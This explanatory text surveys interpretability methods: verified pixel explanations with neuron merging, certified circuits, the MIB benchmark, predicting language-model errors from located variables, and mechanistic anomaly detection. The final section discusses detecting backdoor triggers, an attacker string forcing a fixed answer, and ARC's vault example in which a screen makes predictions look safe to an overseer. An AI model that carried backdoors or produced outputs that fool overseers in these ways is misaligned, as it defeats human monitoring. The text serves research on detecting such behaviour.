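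An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and so needs 784 checks, each of which can be slow. A verifier can't test every permitted image, because brightness varies continuously. It can instead split the problem into cases, according to whether each rectifier passes on its total or outputs zero. If the permitted changes allow either outcome for 100 neurons, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Verifiers can usually skip most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

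### A smaller network that contains the original's outputs

Network D shows how merging makes a check easier. It receives three pixels, a, b and c, with brightness from 0 to 1, and has four neurons:

- h₁ = 3a
- h₂ = b + 2c
- h₃ = b + c
- h₄ = b

None of these totals can be negative, so we can ignore the rectifier. The output is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ + h₄ − 2, which is the lead of "cat" over "dog". In the image we want to explain, all three pixels are 1, so the lead is 3 and the network predicts "cat". To keep the numbers simple, we let a free pixel take any value from 0 to 1.

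Suppose we free b. Then h₂ lies between 2 and 3, h₃ between 1 and 2, and h₄ between 0 and 1. The merged network replaces these three neurons with a range for their joint contribution, h₂ − h₃ + h₄, which runs from 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 to 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. Since h₁ is still 3, the lead lies between 1 and 4, so the prediction cannot change.

This guarantee also holds for the original network. For any value of b, the true contribution of the three neurons is between 0 and 3, so the true lead is one that the merged network allows. If every lead it allows is positive, the true lead is positive too. In a deeper network, the same argument applies layer by layer. With more than two classes, the lowest possible score for the predicted class must be at least as high as the highest possible score for any other class.

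Like abstract interpretation, merging gives safe bounds instead of the exact match that Jenner's consistency condition requires.

Bassan and colleagues took this construction from *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023). It loses the least precision when the merged neurons barely vary across the permitted inputs. For example, sigmoid neurons have activations between 0 and 1, and many stay close to 1 under any small change to the image. An older method, *DeepAbstract* (2020), keeps one neuron to represent a group of similar ones and adds their outgoing weights together. The smaller network gives an output close to the original network's instead of a range, so a proof also needs a limit on the difference between the two outputs.

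### Splitting neurons when a check fails

A failed check on the merged network settles nothing, because the merging itself may have caused the failure. Bassan and colleagues therefore use a procedure called abstraction refinement, which adds detail only where a check needs it:

1. Merge neurons until 10% of the original number remain, and try to free a pixel.
2. If the merged network guarantees the prediction, leave the pixel free and go on to the next.
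3. If not, find an input for which the guarantee fails and run the original network on it. If the prediction really changes, keep the pixel fixed.
4. If the prediction does not change, split some of the merged neurons, so that the network grows by 10% of the original number, and check again.

The next pixel starts at the level of detail that the last one required. For Network D, the procedure could run as follows:

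| Free pixels | Merged neurons | Possible lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | h₂, h₃, h₄ | 1 to 4 | b stays free |
| b, c | h₂, h₃, h₄ | −1 to 5 | Undecided |
| b, c | h₄ only | 1 to 3 | c stays free |
| a, b, c | h₄ only | −2 to 3 | a must stay fixed |

The lead of −1 in the undecided check is an artefact, because it combines h₂ = 0, which requires b and c to be 0, with h₃ = 2, which requires both to be 1. After the split, the verifier can derive that h₂ − h₃ = c, which is never negative. The split would not help a verifier that tracked only the range of each neuron. In the last check, an image with all pixels at 0 has a true lead of −2, so a has to stay in the explanation.

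If the verifier eventually settles every check and both methods go through the pixels in the same order, this procedure finds the same set as the standard method. Any advantage comes from settling many of the checks on small networks.

### Run times and explanation sizes

Bassan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and on GTSRB (German traffic signs). The MNIST network had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. The other two had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by a few ordinary layers. The standard method was the baseline:

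| Dataset | Pixels | Time without merging | Time with merging | Explanation size without merging | Explanation size with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Merging reduced the average time to explain a prediction by 36% to 56%, although a traffic sign still took almost three hours. The explanation sizes come from runs that Bassan and colleagues stopped after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively. By then the method had freed more pixels with merging than without, but given enough time the explanations would be the same size.

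Changing the size of the network during the search left fewer pixels fixed than keeping it constant. On MNIST, a network that always kept 10% of the neurons left 507 pixels fixed at the time limit, because its ranges were too wide to free many. One that always kept 90% was slow and left 373, and one that always kept half left 286. The full procedure, which changes the size, left 204.

The gain was smaller for some other networks. On an MNIST network with rectifiers, merging only reduced the explanation from 440 pixels to 380 within 20 seconds. On three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size, it saved 29%, 25% and 29% of the time, so the advantage did not grow with network size. In a small language test, both methods found explanations of the same average size, in 0.66 seconds with merging and 0.71 without.

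Bassan and colleagues also compared their explanations with those of Anchors and SIS, which search for sufficient sets by sampling altered inputs. Only 25% of the Anchors explanations for MNIST were sufficient by the formal definition, as were 3% for CIFAR-10 and 17% for GTSRB. For SIS, the figures were 22%, 0% and 6%. This test favours the verified method, since Anchors is designed only to find sets that are nearly always sufficient. Anchors took about a second or less per image, so it is still a good option when no guarantee is needed. SIS took 323 seconds on MNIST, longer than the verified method.

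### Faster checks and larger networks

These proofs can also be sped up without merging neurons. FAME calculates a limit on how far each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead, then frees many pixels together. Suppose the lead is 10 and four pixels could reduce it by at most 2, 3, 4 and 6. The first three are safe to free together because their limits add up to 9, which is less than the lead. Checking each pixel separately against the original image would be misleading, because each of the four is harmless alone but together they could reduce the lead by up to 15.

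On a convolutional network for GTSRB, FAME took 7.4 seconds to find explanations that averaged 322 pixels. VeriX+, an earlier method that runs its checks on the full network, took 185 seconds, and its explanations averaged 338 pixels. On another GTSRB network, FAME was again faster, but its explanations were larger, at 333 pixels compared with 313 for VeriX+. Boumazouza and colleagues did not compare FAME with neuron merging, so it is unclear which abstraction works better.

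De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, made the checks faster without merging neurons. Their program reuses work from earlier checks and searches for a changed prediction near the most promising input found so far. For a GTSRB network with two layers of 50 neurons, this cut the time from 477 to 30 seconds.

Larger networks were much harder. One convolutional network had about 230,000 activations, and De Palma and colleagues allowed 60 seconds for each check. Standard explanations took about four hours per MNIST image and seven per CIFAR-10 image, and contained 452 and 731 pixels on average. The verifier never found an input that changed the prediction, so every one of those pixels was included only because the verifier had run out of time.

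De Palma and colleagues proposed reporting unresolved pixels separately and leaving them free in later checks. On MNIST, this gave averages, over only three images, of 207 pixels for which the verifier found a changed prediction and 249 unresolved ones, in about 74 minutes. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, verifiers still could not handle state-of-the-art networks in late 2026.

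### The choice of permitted changes

A larger radius gives a stronger guarantee but requires fixing more pixels. In a separate MNIST experiment, Bassan and colleagues found that explanations averaged 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007, 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. The order in which pixels were checked also affected their size. Starting with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive gave 153 pixels, while following their order in the image gave 231.

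The main experiments used a radius of 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB, and 0.001 for CIFAR-10, whose network was less robust. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. This limits what we can conclude from a pixel being free. At the coarsest level, the procedure freed the red ring around the edge of one traffic sign. Bassan and colleagues suggest that the ring was not very important, but the guarantee covers only rings that are very slightly lighter or darker, and the network might well give a different answer if the ring were missing.

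*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) removes the restriction to a small radius and uses the activity of internal neurons to make the calculation feasible. Its experiments are a proof of concept. Pixels can then take any value, but most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a photograph. A pixel may therefore have to stay fixed only because of images that nobody would show the network.

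### Features and mechanisms

A sufficient set of features describes a network's behaviour near one input. Networks A and B have the same sufficient sets as long as both inputs stay between 0 and 10, although their internal steps differ. The proof that a set is sufficient uses the network's internal steps, but the resulting set of pixels contains no information about them.

The explanations can still help check what a network relies on. In GTSRB, 93% of the pixels in the verified explanations fell within the area people had marked as the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. This is evidence about where the decisive pixels are, not how the network combines them.

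Bassan and colleagues suggest that the explanations found at successive levels of merging give a finer-grained interpretation of a prediction. This interpretation calls for caution, because the level at which a pixel becomes free partly reflects the order of the checks. When we freed b first in network D, c required a split. If we free c first, the merged network again gives a lead between 1 and 4, and b then requires the split. The merged neurons also need not share a function, because the method groups them to keep the ranges narrow.

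### Circuits with provable guarantees

To prove that a circuit agrees with its network, Hadad and colleagues join the two into one network with a shared input. A verifier can then bound the difference between their outputs for every permitted input. The search starts with the whole network and removes components by setting their activations to zero, as long as the proof still succeeds. Each circuit covers three images and small changes to them.

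| Network | Components | Circuit from samples | Share of these that pass verification | Circuit from proofs | Time for proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second to find, and the circuits needed for the proofs were only slightly larger. However, the networks are tiny, and for these classifiers the guarantee covers only the score of the correct class, which must stay within a tolerance. Another class could still score higher in the circuit, so the circuit's prediction might differ from the network's. On MNIST, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average circuit size to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

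Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits whose removed components could take any activations that arise from a region of inputs. For CIFAR-10, these circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average, so they simplified the network very little.

Minimality is more complicated for circuits than for pixels because adding a component to a circuit can destroy a guarantee, while fixing another pixel never does. Suppose a circuit contains one component that holds the right answer, 0 or 1, and two identical components that each reverse it when active, so that together they cancel out. Removing any one of the three components breaks the circuit, but removing the identical pair leaves it correct. Hadad and colleagues proved that this cannot happen under certain conditions on the permitted inputs and replacement activations.

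In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a different guarantee, which extends to larger models such as GPT-2 small. They run an existing circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of the example inputs and keep only the components that it selects consistently. In their main image experiments, the resulting circuit provably stays the same, with 99.9% confidence, if someone adds, removes or replaces one example.

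A stable circuit is not necessarily faithful to the network. On a set of difficult photographs, the full image network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues count this as better generalisation, but they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, where a circuit that always answered with that class would score 100%. A circuit that answers correctly where the network is wrong also cannot explain why the network made the mistake.

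## Locating a language model's variables, and predicting its errors from them

Researchers can run interchange interventions on language models with billions of parameters and compare the results with those of simpler methods, although the interventions offer no proofs. A 2025 benchmark scores how well several methods locate the variables of a known algorithm. Another study from that year tests whether the located variables help predict which of a model's answers are wrong.

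### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025. One part of it scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for locating variables. According to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the second part covers these tasks:

- completing a sentence with the name of its indirect object
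- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the prompt
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, from a collection called ARC
- questions about the country, continent or language of a city, from a dataset called RAVEL

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, which have between 117 million and 8 billion parameters. The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model answers correctly at least 75% of the time.

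An entrant submits a reversible function that rewrites activations in new coordinates, and a list of the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy on fixed pairs of inputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) illustrates a swap with a question about the colour of coconuts. The options are labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is right, so the answer is C. In the source question, the labels are K, B, Q and D, and the fourth option is right. Copying the position of the right option from the source question should change the answer to the coconut question to A, its fourth label, while copying the answer letter should change it to D.

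The benchmark compares the coordinates that distributed alignment search learns with three other sets:

- **Raw neurons** are the activations as they stand.
- **Principal components** are the directions along which the activations vary most.
- **Sparse autoencoder features** are a learned dictionary of directions.

For each of these three sets, a program learns a mask that selects which coordinates to copy. The simplest baseline copies the whole list of activations. Muratore and Mathis later added random directions as a floor. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1, averaged across layers, with the best layer in brackets:

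| Method | Position of right option, colours | Position of right option, science | Carried 1 in addition | Continent | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| Raw neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
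| Whole list | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |
| Random directions | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | – | – |

Training a sparse autoencoder did not help on MIB's colour, science, addition and city tasks. Raw neurons had a higher average than its features in all 16 comparisons across Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. Principal components beat raw neurons in only 2 of 18 comparisons, both for the position variable in the science questions. These comparisons are fair in that the same kind of mask selects the coordinates each time, but they cover only variables that researchers had already specified. People also use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts that nobody has proposed, which MIB does not test.

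Distributed alignment search beat raw neurons in 17 of the 18 comparisons. It has an advantage because it can use any directions and is trained on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. Its lead also depends on the layer. For the answer letter in the colour task, copying the whole activation vector reached 99% or 100% at the best layer of every model, because late activations already contain the answer. A learned rotation is more useful for the position variable, where copying the whole vector at the best layer of Llama-3.1 reached only 68%.

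No method located the carried 1 well in Gemma-2. Distributed alignment search averaged 31%, raw neurons 33% and random directions 26%. Muratore and Mathis note that versions of the MIB paper give different addition scores, and they use the version they could reproduce from the published code.

Later entries raised some of the scores. In a shared task in 2025, one team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search. On Llama-3.1, this raised the average for continents from 75% to 84% and for countries from 58% to 70%, but it did not help with the carried 1. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, the problem described by Sutter and colleagues' theorem. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports a method that uses no labels and decomposes activations according to their local geometry. With the same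 masking step, it consistently beat the other unsupervised methods on the colour and city tasks, so not every dictionary learned without labels scores as poorly as sparse autoencoders.

### From a located variable to a predicted mistake

A high score on MIB shows that a method can control a variable, but not that the variable is useful for anything else. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used the located variables for a practical task, predicting whether a model's answer is correct. The study mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and algorithms from earlier research.

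Their main method is called counterfactual simulation. Suppose the prompt says that Ann and Tom were working at a café and that Tom decided to give a drink to someone. The right answer is Ann, and the variable records whether the name that appears only once came first or second. The method works as follows:

1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly, and use distributed alignment search to locate the variable.
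2. Run the model on the new prompt. If it answers "Ann", the variable should have the value "first".
3. Copy the variable's coordinates from this run into runs on several of the collected prompts, which mention other people.
4. Count how often the model now gives the first name in those prompts.

If the first name appears in 19 of 20 runs, the score is 0.95 and the answer is probably correct, whereas a score of 0.55 (11 runs) makes the answer suspect. The idea is that a model still using its usual algorithm should produce a value that works in any context. Another version uses the probability of the expected words instead of a count.

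This check can miss a mistake. If the model wrongly computes "second" and answers "Tom", the copied value will reliably produce second names, and the wrong answer will get a high score. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected value to come from the prompt instead of the model's answer, which would expose the mistake but requires knowing the right value in advance.

Another method, value probing, takes less computation because it needs no swaps once the variable has been found. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from its coordinates. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value, so 0.98 for "first" suggests that the model's answer is correct, while 0.55 suggests that it may be wrong.

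### Results on familiar and shifted inputs

Huang and colleagues used five tasks. Four were the name task, the price-limit question from the Alpaca experiment, identifying the country a city is in, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In the fifth, they instructed the model to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter, and counted it as a mistake if the model revealed that a passage came from the books. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the algorithm, such as replacing dollars with another currency.

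One baseline was the model's confidence, measured by the probability of its output. The other was an ordinary probe, trained on correct and incorrect answers to predict correctness from the activations at the end of the prompt. The table gives the AUROC for test sets in which half the answers were wrong. The confidence column shows the best of four versions in each row, which favours this baseline.

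| Task | Inputs | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| | Different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names | Familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Countries | Familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.908 |
| | Prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
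| | Example cities from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU | Familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| | Distracting fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| | Longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| | Reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

On familiar inputs, a simpler method matched or beat counterfactual simulation in three of the five tasks. On shifted inputs, Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of ten conditions and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

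Counterfactual simulation had its largest leads over the better baseline in the price and name tasks, at more than 0.2 in the shifted conditions above. But a few lines of code can solve both tasks, and comparing the code's answers with the model's would identify every mistake, for an AUROC of 1. In the other tasks, where such a check is harder or impossible, the leads in the table were between 0.03 and 0.08, and confidence scored higher on the longer Harry Potter passages.

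### Why a gain might appear only under a shift

On familiar inputs, a probe can predict mistakes from anything that happens to accompany them. For example, a model might get long names wrong more often than short ones. A probe that detected long names would then predict mistakes well, even if the model's algorithm didn't use length. With Chinese names, mistakes might have nothing to do with length, and the probe would fail. The position variable should remain informative because the model's ability to choose the right name depends on it. Huang and colleagues found that many internal features predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but very few still did when the kind of input changed. Those few were the features that had causal effects on the answer.

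They also trained an ordinary correctness probe at the variable's location, which helps separate the effect of the location from that of the method. Moving the probe there raised its AUROC from 0.607 to 0.806 with Chinese names and from 0.627 to 0.693 with a different currency. Counterfactual simulation still did much better, at 0.997 and 0.856, so both the location and the swaps seem to have contributed. In MMLU and the Harry Potter task, the variable was already at the end of the prompt, and moving the probe made almost no difference.

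The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence also grew as the task became harder. In one version of the country task, the prompt included two example cities from a single country. With Vietnamese examples, the model was 89% accurate and both methods had an AUROC of about 0.93. With Surinamese examples, the model's accuracy fell to 72%, and the AUROC dropped to 0.74 for confidence but stayed at 0.93 for counterfactual simulation.

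These results partly support the claim that mechanisms generalise better than fits to behaviour, which is close to Jenner's hypothesis about robust approximation. However, Huang and colleagues tested only shifts that leave the task's algorithm intact and noticeably lower accuracy, and a method that checks for the algorithm should do well under these. The results are weaker evidence about shifts that require a different algorithm. The ordinary probe also reads internal activations, so its failures show the weakness of correlations in general, whether they come from inside the model or from its behaviour. Predicting that an answer is wrong is also easier than predicting the model's output.

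### Algorithms and labelled pairs

Both MIB and counterfactual simulation start from an already proposed algorithm. Huang and colleagues argue that a partial account is enough, since all MMLU questions share a multiple-choice format even though nobody knows how the model solves each one. On familiar inputs, the method did worst on MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.785 compared with 0.810 for confidence. They attribute this to how little the shared format reveals about the model's reasoning.

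Distributed alignment search also needs labelled pairs of inputs, and Huang and colleagues sampled 10,000 from prompts that the model answered correctly. But counterfactual simulation does not need examples of mistakes, which is an advantage over an ordinary probe when mistakes are rare. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, because every new prompt requires a run for each collected prompt, so Huang and colleagues did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model.

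In Muratore and Mathis's method, a researcher lists the answers that a variable can produce and states which of them a swap should yield. Training uses the model's own probabilities for those answers as targets, so the researcher needs neither a full algorithm nor labelled pairs. With equal data and training, the method performed about as well as distributed alignment search, though it did worse on RAVEL. In one test on Gemma-2, it scored 90.8% with randomly paired prompts, compared with 91.4% for training on labelled pairs. The labelled pairs helped mostly by supplying varied source prompts, which random pairing can draw from a larger pool.

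Training on the model's own answers also helped on questions it got wrong. Muratore and Mathis copied activations from one science question into another and checked whether the model repeated its answer to the first question. When that answer was wrong, the model repeated it 85.9% of the time with targets based on its own answers, but only 72.1% of the time with targets based on the correct answers. A search trained on correct answers may therefore partly miss the state that leads to a wrong one, which matters for predicting mistakes. Listing the possible answers is not always easy, though. For the carried 1 in addition, the researcher has to work out the sum both with and without it, which means solving the task.

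### A test on judging code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both of Huang and colleagues' methods to a less artificial task. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged with a "yes" or "no" whether each program was correct. The aim was to predict whether the verdict was right. After training each predictor on programs in Python, C++ or Java, Campos and colleagues tested it on the same language and on the other two:

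| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the ordinary probe again did as well as the causal methods in the original language but worse in a new one. The value probe's average lead over the best other method was 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

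The gain in Qwen3-Coder came from the located variable itself. The variable occupied only six coordinates, and a probe trained on so few might transfer well simply because it has fewer accidental correlations to learn. To test this, Campos and colleagues trained the same probe on random sets of six coordinates. It reached only 0.48 to 0.61 in new languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 with the learned coordinates. The value probe also did as well as counterfactual simulation, which needs 16 extra runs per program to swap values. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, value probing usually did much worse than counterfactual simulation.

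The causal methods' advantage was narrower than the averages suggest, because it came mainly from recognising programming problems on which the model was an unreliable judge. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on programs for the same problem, all the trained methods had an AUROC of about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder in new languages. The causal methods also had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself was correct.

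The predictors transferred less well between benchmarks than between languages. Campos and colleagues trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. All the trained methods, including the causal ones, scored between 0.45 and 0.49, worse than guessing and worse than confidence, which scored 0.55. When the methods were trained on the practical tasks and tested on the puzzles, the value probe scored 0.695, only slightly above confidence at 0.669, and the ordinary probe scored 0.516.

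These experiments also show that being able to control a variable doesn't guarantee being able to predict mistakes from it. Huang and colleagues had found that higher interchange intervention accuracy generally went with better predictions, except when the accuracy was already close to 100%. Some variables in early layers had strong effects on the answer but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The mismatch was greater in gpt-oss. At layers where 91% to 95% of swaps succeeded, the value probe's AUROC in new languages was 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random coordinates. At two earlier layers, only 54% to 64% of swaps succeeded, but the AUROC was 0.56 to 0.68. Campos and colleagues therefore chose layers by how well they predicted mistakes on held-out programs, not by their interchange intervention accuracy.

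## Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

The methods that predict a language model's errors need a researcher to propose an algorithm first. Jenner hoped that anomaly detection could skip this step, because a program could search for an abstraction and use it even if nobody understood it. In the *Research agenda*, Jenner suggested that abstractions might define what it means for a mechanism to explain an output, but had not yet thought much about anomaly detection, which soon became Jenner's main interest. In a comment on the proof about minimal abstractions, Jenner wrote of a plan to wait for experimental results before explaining how abstractions would help.

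### The detection task

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that a network produces for unusual reasons. The detector is given the network and a set of trusted inputs, and must classify each untrusted input as normal or anomalous.

Whoever builds the detector can study the network and the trusted inputs. They may also have some untrusted inputs, but no labels showing which are anomalous. With labels, they could train a probe, but *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes, points out that this wouldn't teach the probe to react to a kind of behaviour that never occurred in its training data.

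Whether an output is anomalous in this sense depends on how the network produced it. ARC explains that a network can process a strange input in its usual way, or an ordinary input in an unusual way. In one of ARC's proposed tests, a language model predicts that a character in a story will scream. If the character is frightened in all the trusted stories, the detector should flag a story in which the model predicts a scream because the character is excited.

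Another test uses a backdoor, a hidden rule that someone trains into a network so that a particular trigger changes its behaviour. The trusted inputs contain no triggers, and the detector has to recognise inputs that contain one. ARC expects this to be far easier than finding the trigger without having seen an input that contains it.

Jenner considered the goal more modest than making a network safe. A detector only has to raise an alarm while the network is running, and it is allowed to flag some harmless oddities. But it won't catch every bad output unless all bad outputs have unusual causes.

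It is also unclear exactly what a detector should flag. Jenner and several collaborators wrote in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024) that there was no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem. They hoped a standard collection of examples would help in the meantime.

One reader suggested using a string of text, found by an attacker, that makes a language model answer "170" to any sum. The test would compare this with a sum that really equals 170, where the output is the same but the computation presumably differs. Jenner liked the idea but saw a problem. If the string is added to a sum that does equal 170, it is unclear how much the string contributed to the answer. With any other sum, the answer is clearly anomalous, but it is also wrong and may be much easier to detect.

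### A diamond behind a screen

ARC's main example is a vault that holds a diamond. A network predicts what a camera will show after any proposed sequence of actions, and the owner chooses actions for which the network predicts a view of the diamond. But a robber could steal the diamond and place a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of it. The network would then correctly predict the same image that the camera would show if the diamond were safe. The actions may be too complicated for the owner to see that they involve a screen.

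Jenner imagined a network that first works out what will happen in the vault and then derives the image. A simple version has three nodes:

- s is 1 if the diamond will be safe, and 0 otherwise
- t is 1 if a screen will hide a theft, and 0 otherwise
- v = s OR t, which is 1 if the camera will show a diamond

The trusted inputs are sequences of actions that people understand well enough to know that no screen is involved, so t is always 0. An abstraction fitted to these inputs can keep s and v, discard t, and use the abstract step v = s.

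| What happens | s | t | Network's v | Abstraction's v | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| A robber takes it in full view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A screen hides the theft | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The network gives the same output in the first and last rows, but the abstraction accounts only for the first. To flag the last row, the detector needs only the fact that v normally equals the value of a certain other node. Nobody has to know that this node represents whether the diamond is safe. Jenner saw this as the main difference from interpretability, which would also require working out what the nodes mean.

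### Detection rules based on abstractions

The consistency condition suggests one detection rule. A program fits an abstraction map A and an abstract step f′ to the trusted inputs. For a new input, it runs the network and measures the error at each step:

error = distance between A(f(m)) and f′(A(m))

Here f(m) is the state that follows m in the network. In practice, each layer may need its own map and abstract step. The detector flags the input if the error is much larger than usual. For example, if 99% of a separate set of trusted inputs have errors below 0.1, the detector could flag every input with an error above 0.1, which should give false alarms on about 1% of similar inputs. The abstraction therefore doesn't have to be exact, as long as its error is larger on anomalous inputs than on normal ones.

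This rule does not work with every consistent abstraction. The black-box abstraction, which finishes the computation inside its own map, makes no errors on any input, so it would never flag an output. In the vault example, it would assign the value 1 to every state of the run with the screen, which matches the output. The program that fits the abstraction therefore needs limits on the maps it can use, which Jenner's theory left unspecified.

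Another rule uses causal scrubbing, which ARC had mentioned as a possible way to define an explanation. As Jenner described it, a program would search for a circuit that preserves the network's performance on trusted inputs under causal scrubbing. It would then flag a new input if scrubbing reduced performance on it far more than on the trusted ones.

In the vault example, the circuit leaves out t, so scrubbing replaces t with its value from a trusted input, which is 0. If the diamond is safe, v is still 1. If a screen hides a theft, v changes from 1 to 0, and the network no longer predicts what the camera will show. Jenner called this "easier said than done", because someone has to decide which circuits to consider and find a good one efficiently.

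A search for the best score under scrubbing can also select a false explanation. *MAD Agenda* gives an example from Redwood Research in which a network answers logic puzzles in an easy mode and a hard mode. In hard mode, a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 20, and declining to answer scores 0. The network guesses in easy mode and always declines in hard mode. The false explanation is that it answers every hard puzzle correctly. Scrubbing then replaces about half of the hard puzzles with easy ones that the network happened to guess correctly, and each of these earns the 10 points for a right answer in hard mode. The average score in hard mode rises from 0 to about 5, although the network cannot solve hard puzzles.

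An explanation can also cover too much. In the vault example, the full rule v = s OR t fits all the trusted inputs too, but it still holds when there is a screen, so the screen would not be flagged. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* suggests that, for each new input, a program could search for any explanation that works on the trusted inputs but fails on the new one, and flag the input if it finds one. Here it would find v = s and flag the screen. The search has to be limited, because otherwise the program could take a good explanation, add an exception for the new input, and flag everything it had not seen before.

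### A Gaussian fitted to activations

The simplest competing method fits a statistical distribution to the activations, in this case a Gaussian (normal) distribution. It scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how far each activation is from its average and how the activations vary together.

For two activations, let z₁ and z₂ be their distances from their averages in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

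distance² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

In the vault network, suppose that s and v both have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on trusted inputs, and that a little noise makes their correlation 0.98 instead of 1. When the diamond is safe, z₁ and z₂ are both 1, and the squared distance is about 1. It is also about 1 when a robber takes the diamond in full view. But when a screen hides the theft, z₁ is −1 and z₂ is 1, and the squared distance is 100.

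The Gaussian therefore detects the screen as clearly as the abstraction does, without information about which node feeds into which. The vault example explains the task but does not show that the task requires an abstraction.

An abstraction would do better than the Gaussian if the activations were related in a way that their correlations didn't capture. Suppose a network has one activation for each of two switches and one for a lamp, which is lit when exactly one switch is up. If all four positions of the switches are equally common, no two of the three activations are correlated. The Gaussian then assigns a squared distance of 3 to every combination, including "both switches up, lamp lit", which never occurs on trusted inputs. An abstraction with the correct rule for the lamp would flag that combination.

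More flexible statistical models could also learn the lamp's rule. Jenner suggested neural networks that estimate how probable a set of activations is, and autoencoders, which compress activations and then try to reconstruct them. An autoencoder trained on trusted inputs should reconstruct unfamiliar activations badly. Jenner considered these methods "arguably" unprincipled because they ignore the structure of the computation, but expected them to be strong baselines. In April 2024, *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* described the baselines as probably much stronger than current interpretability techniques. It still proposed trying abstractions, which seemed less general than ARC's heuristic explanations but practical to use on large networks straight away.

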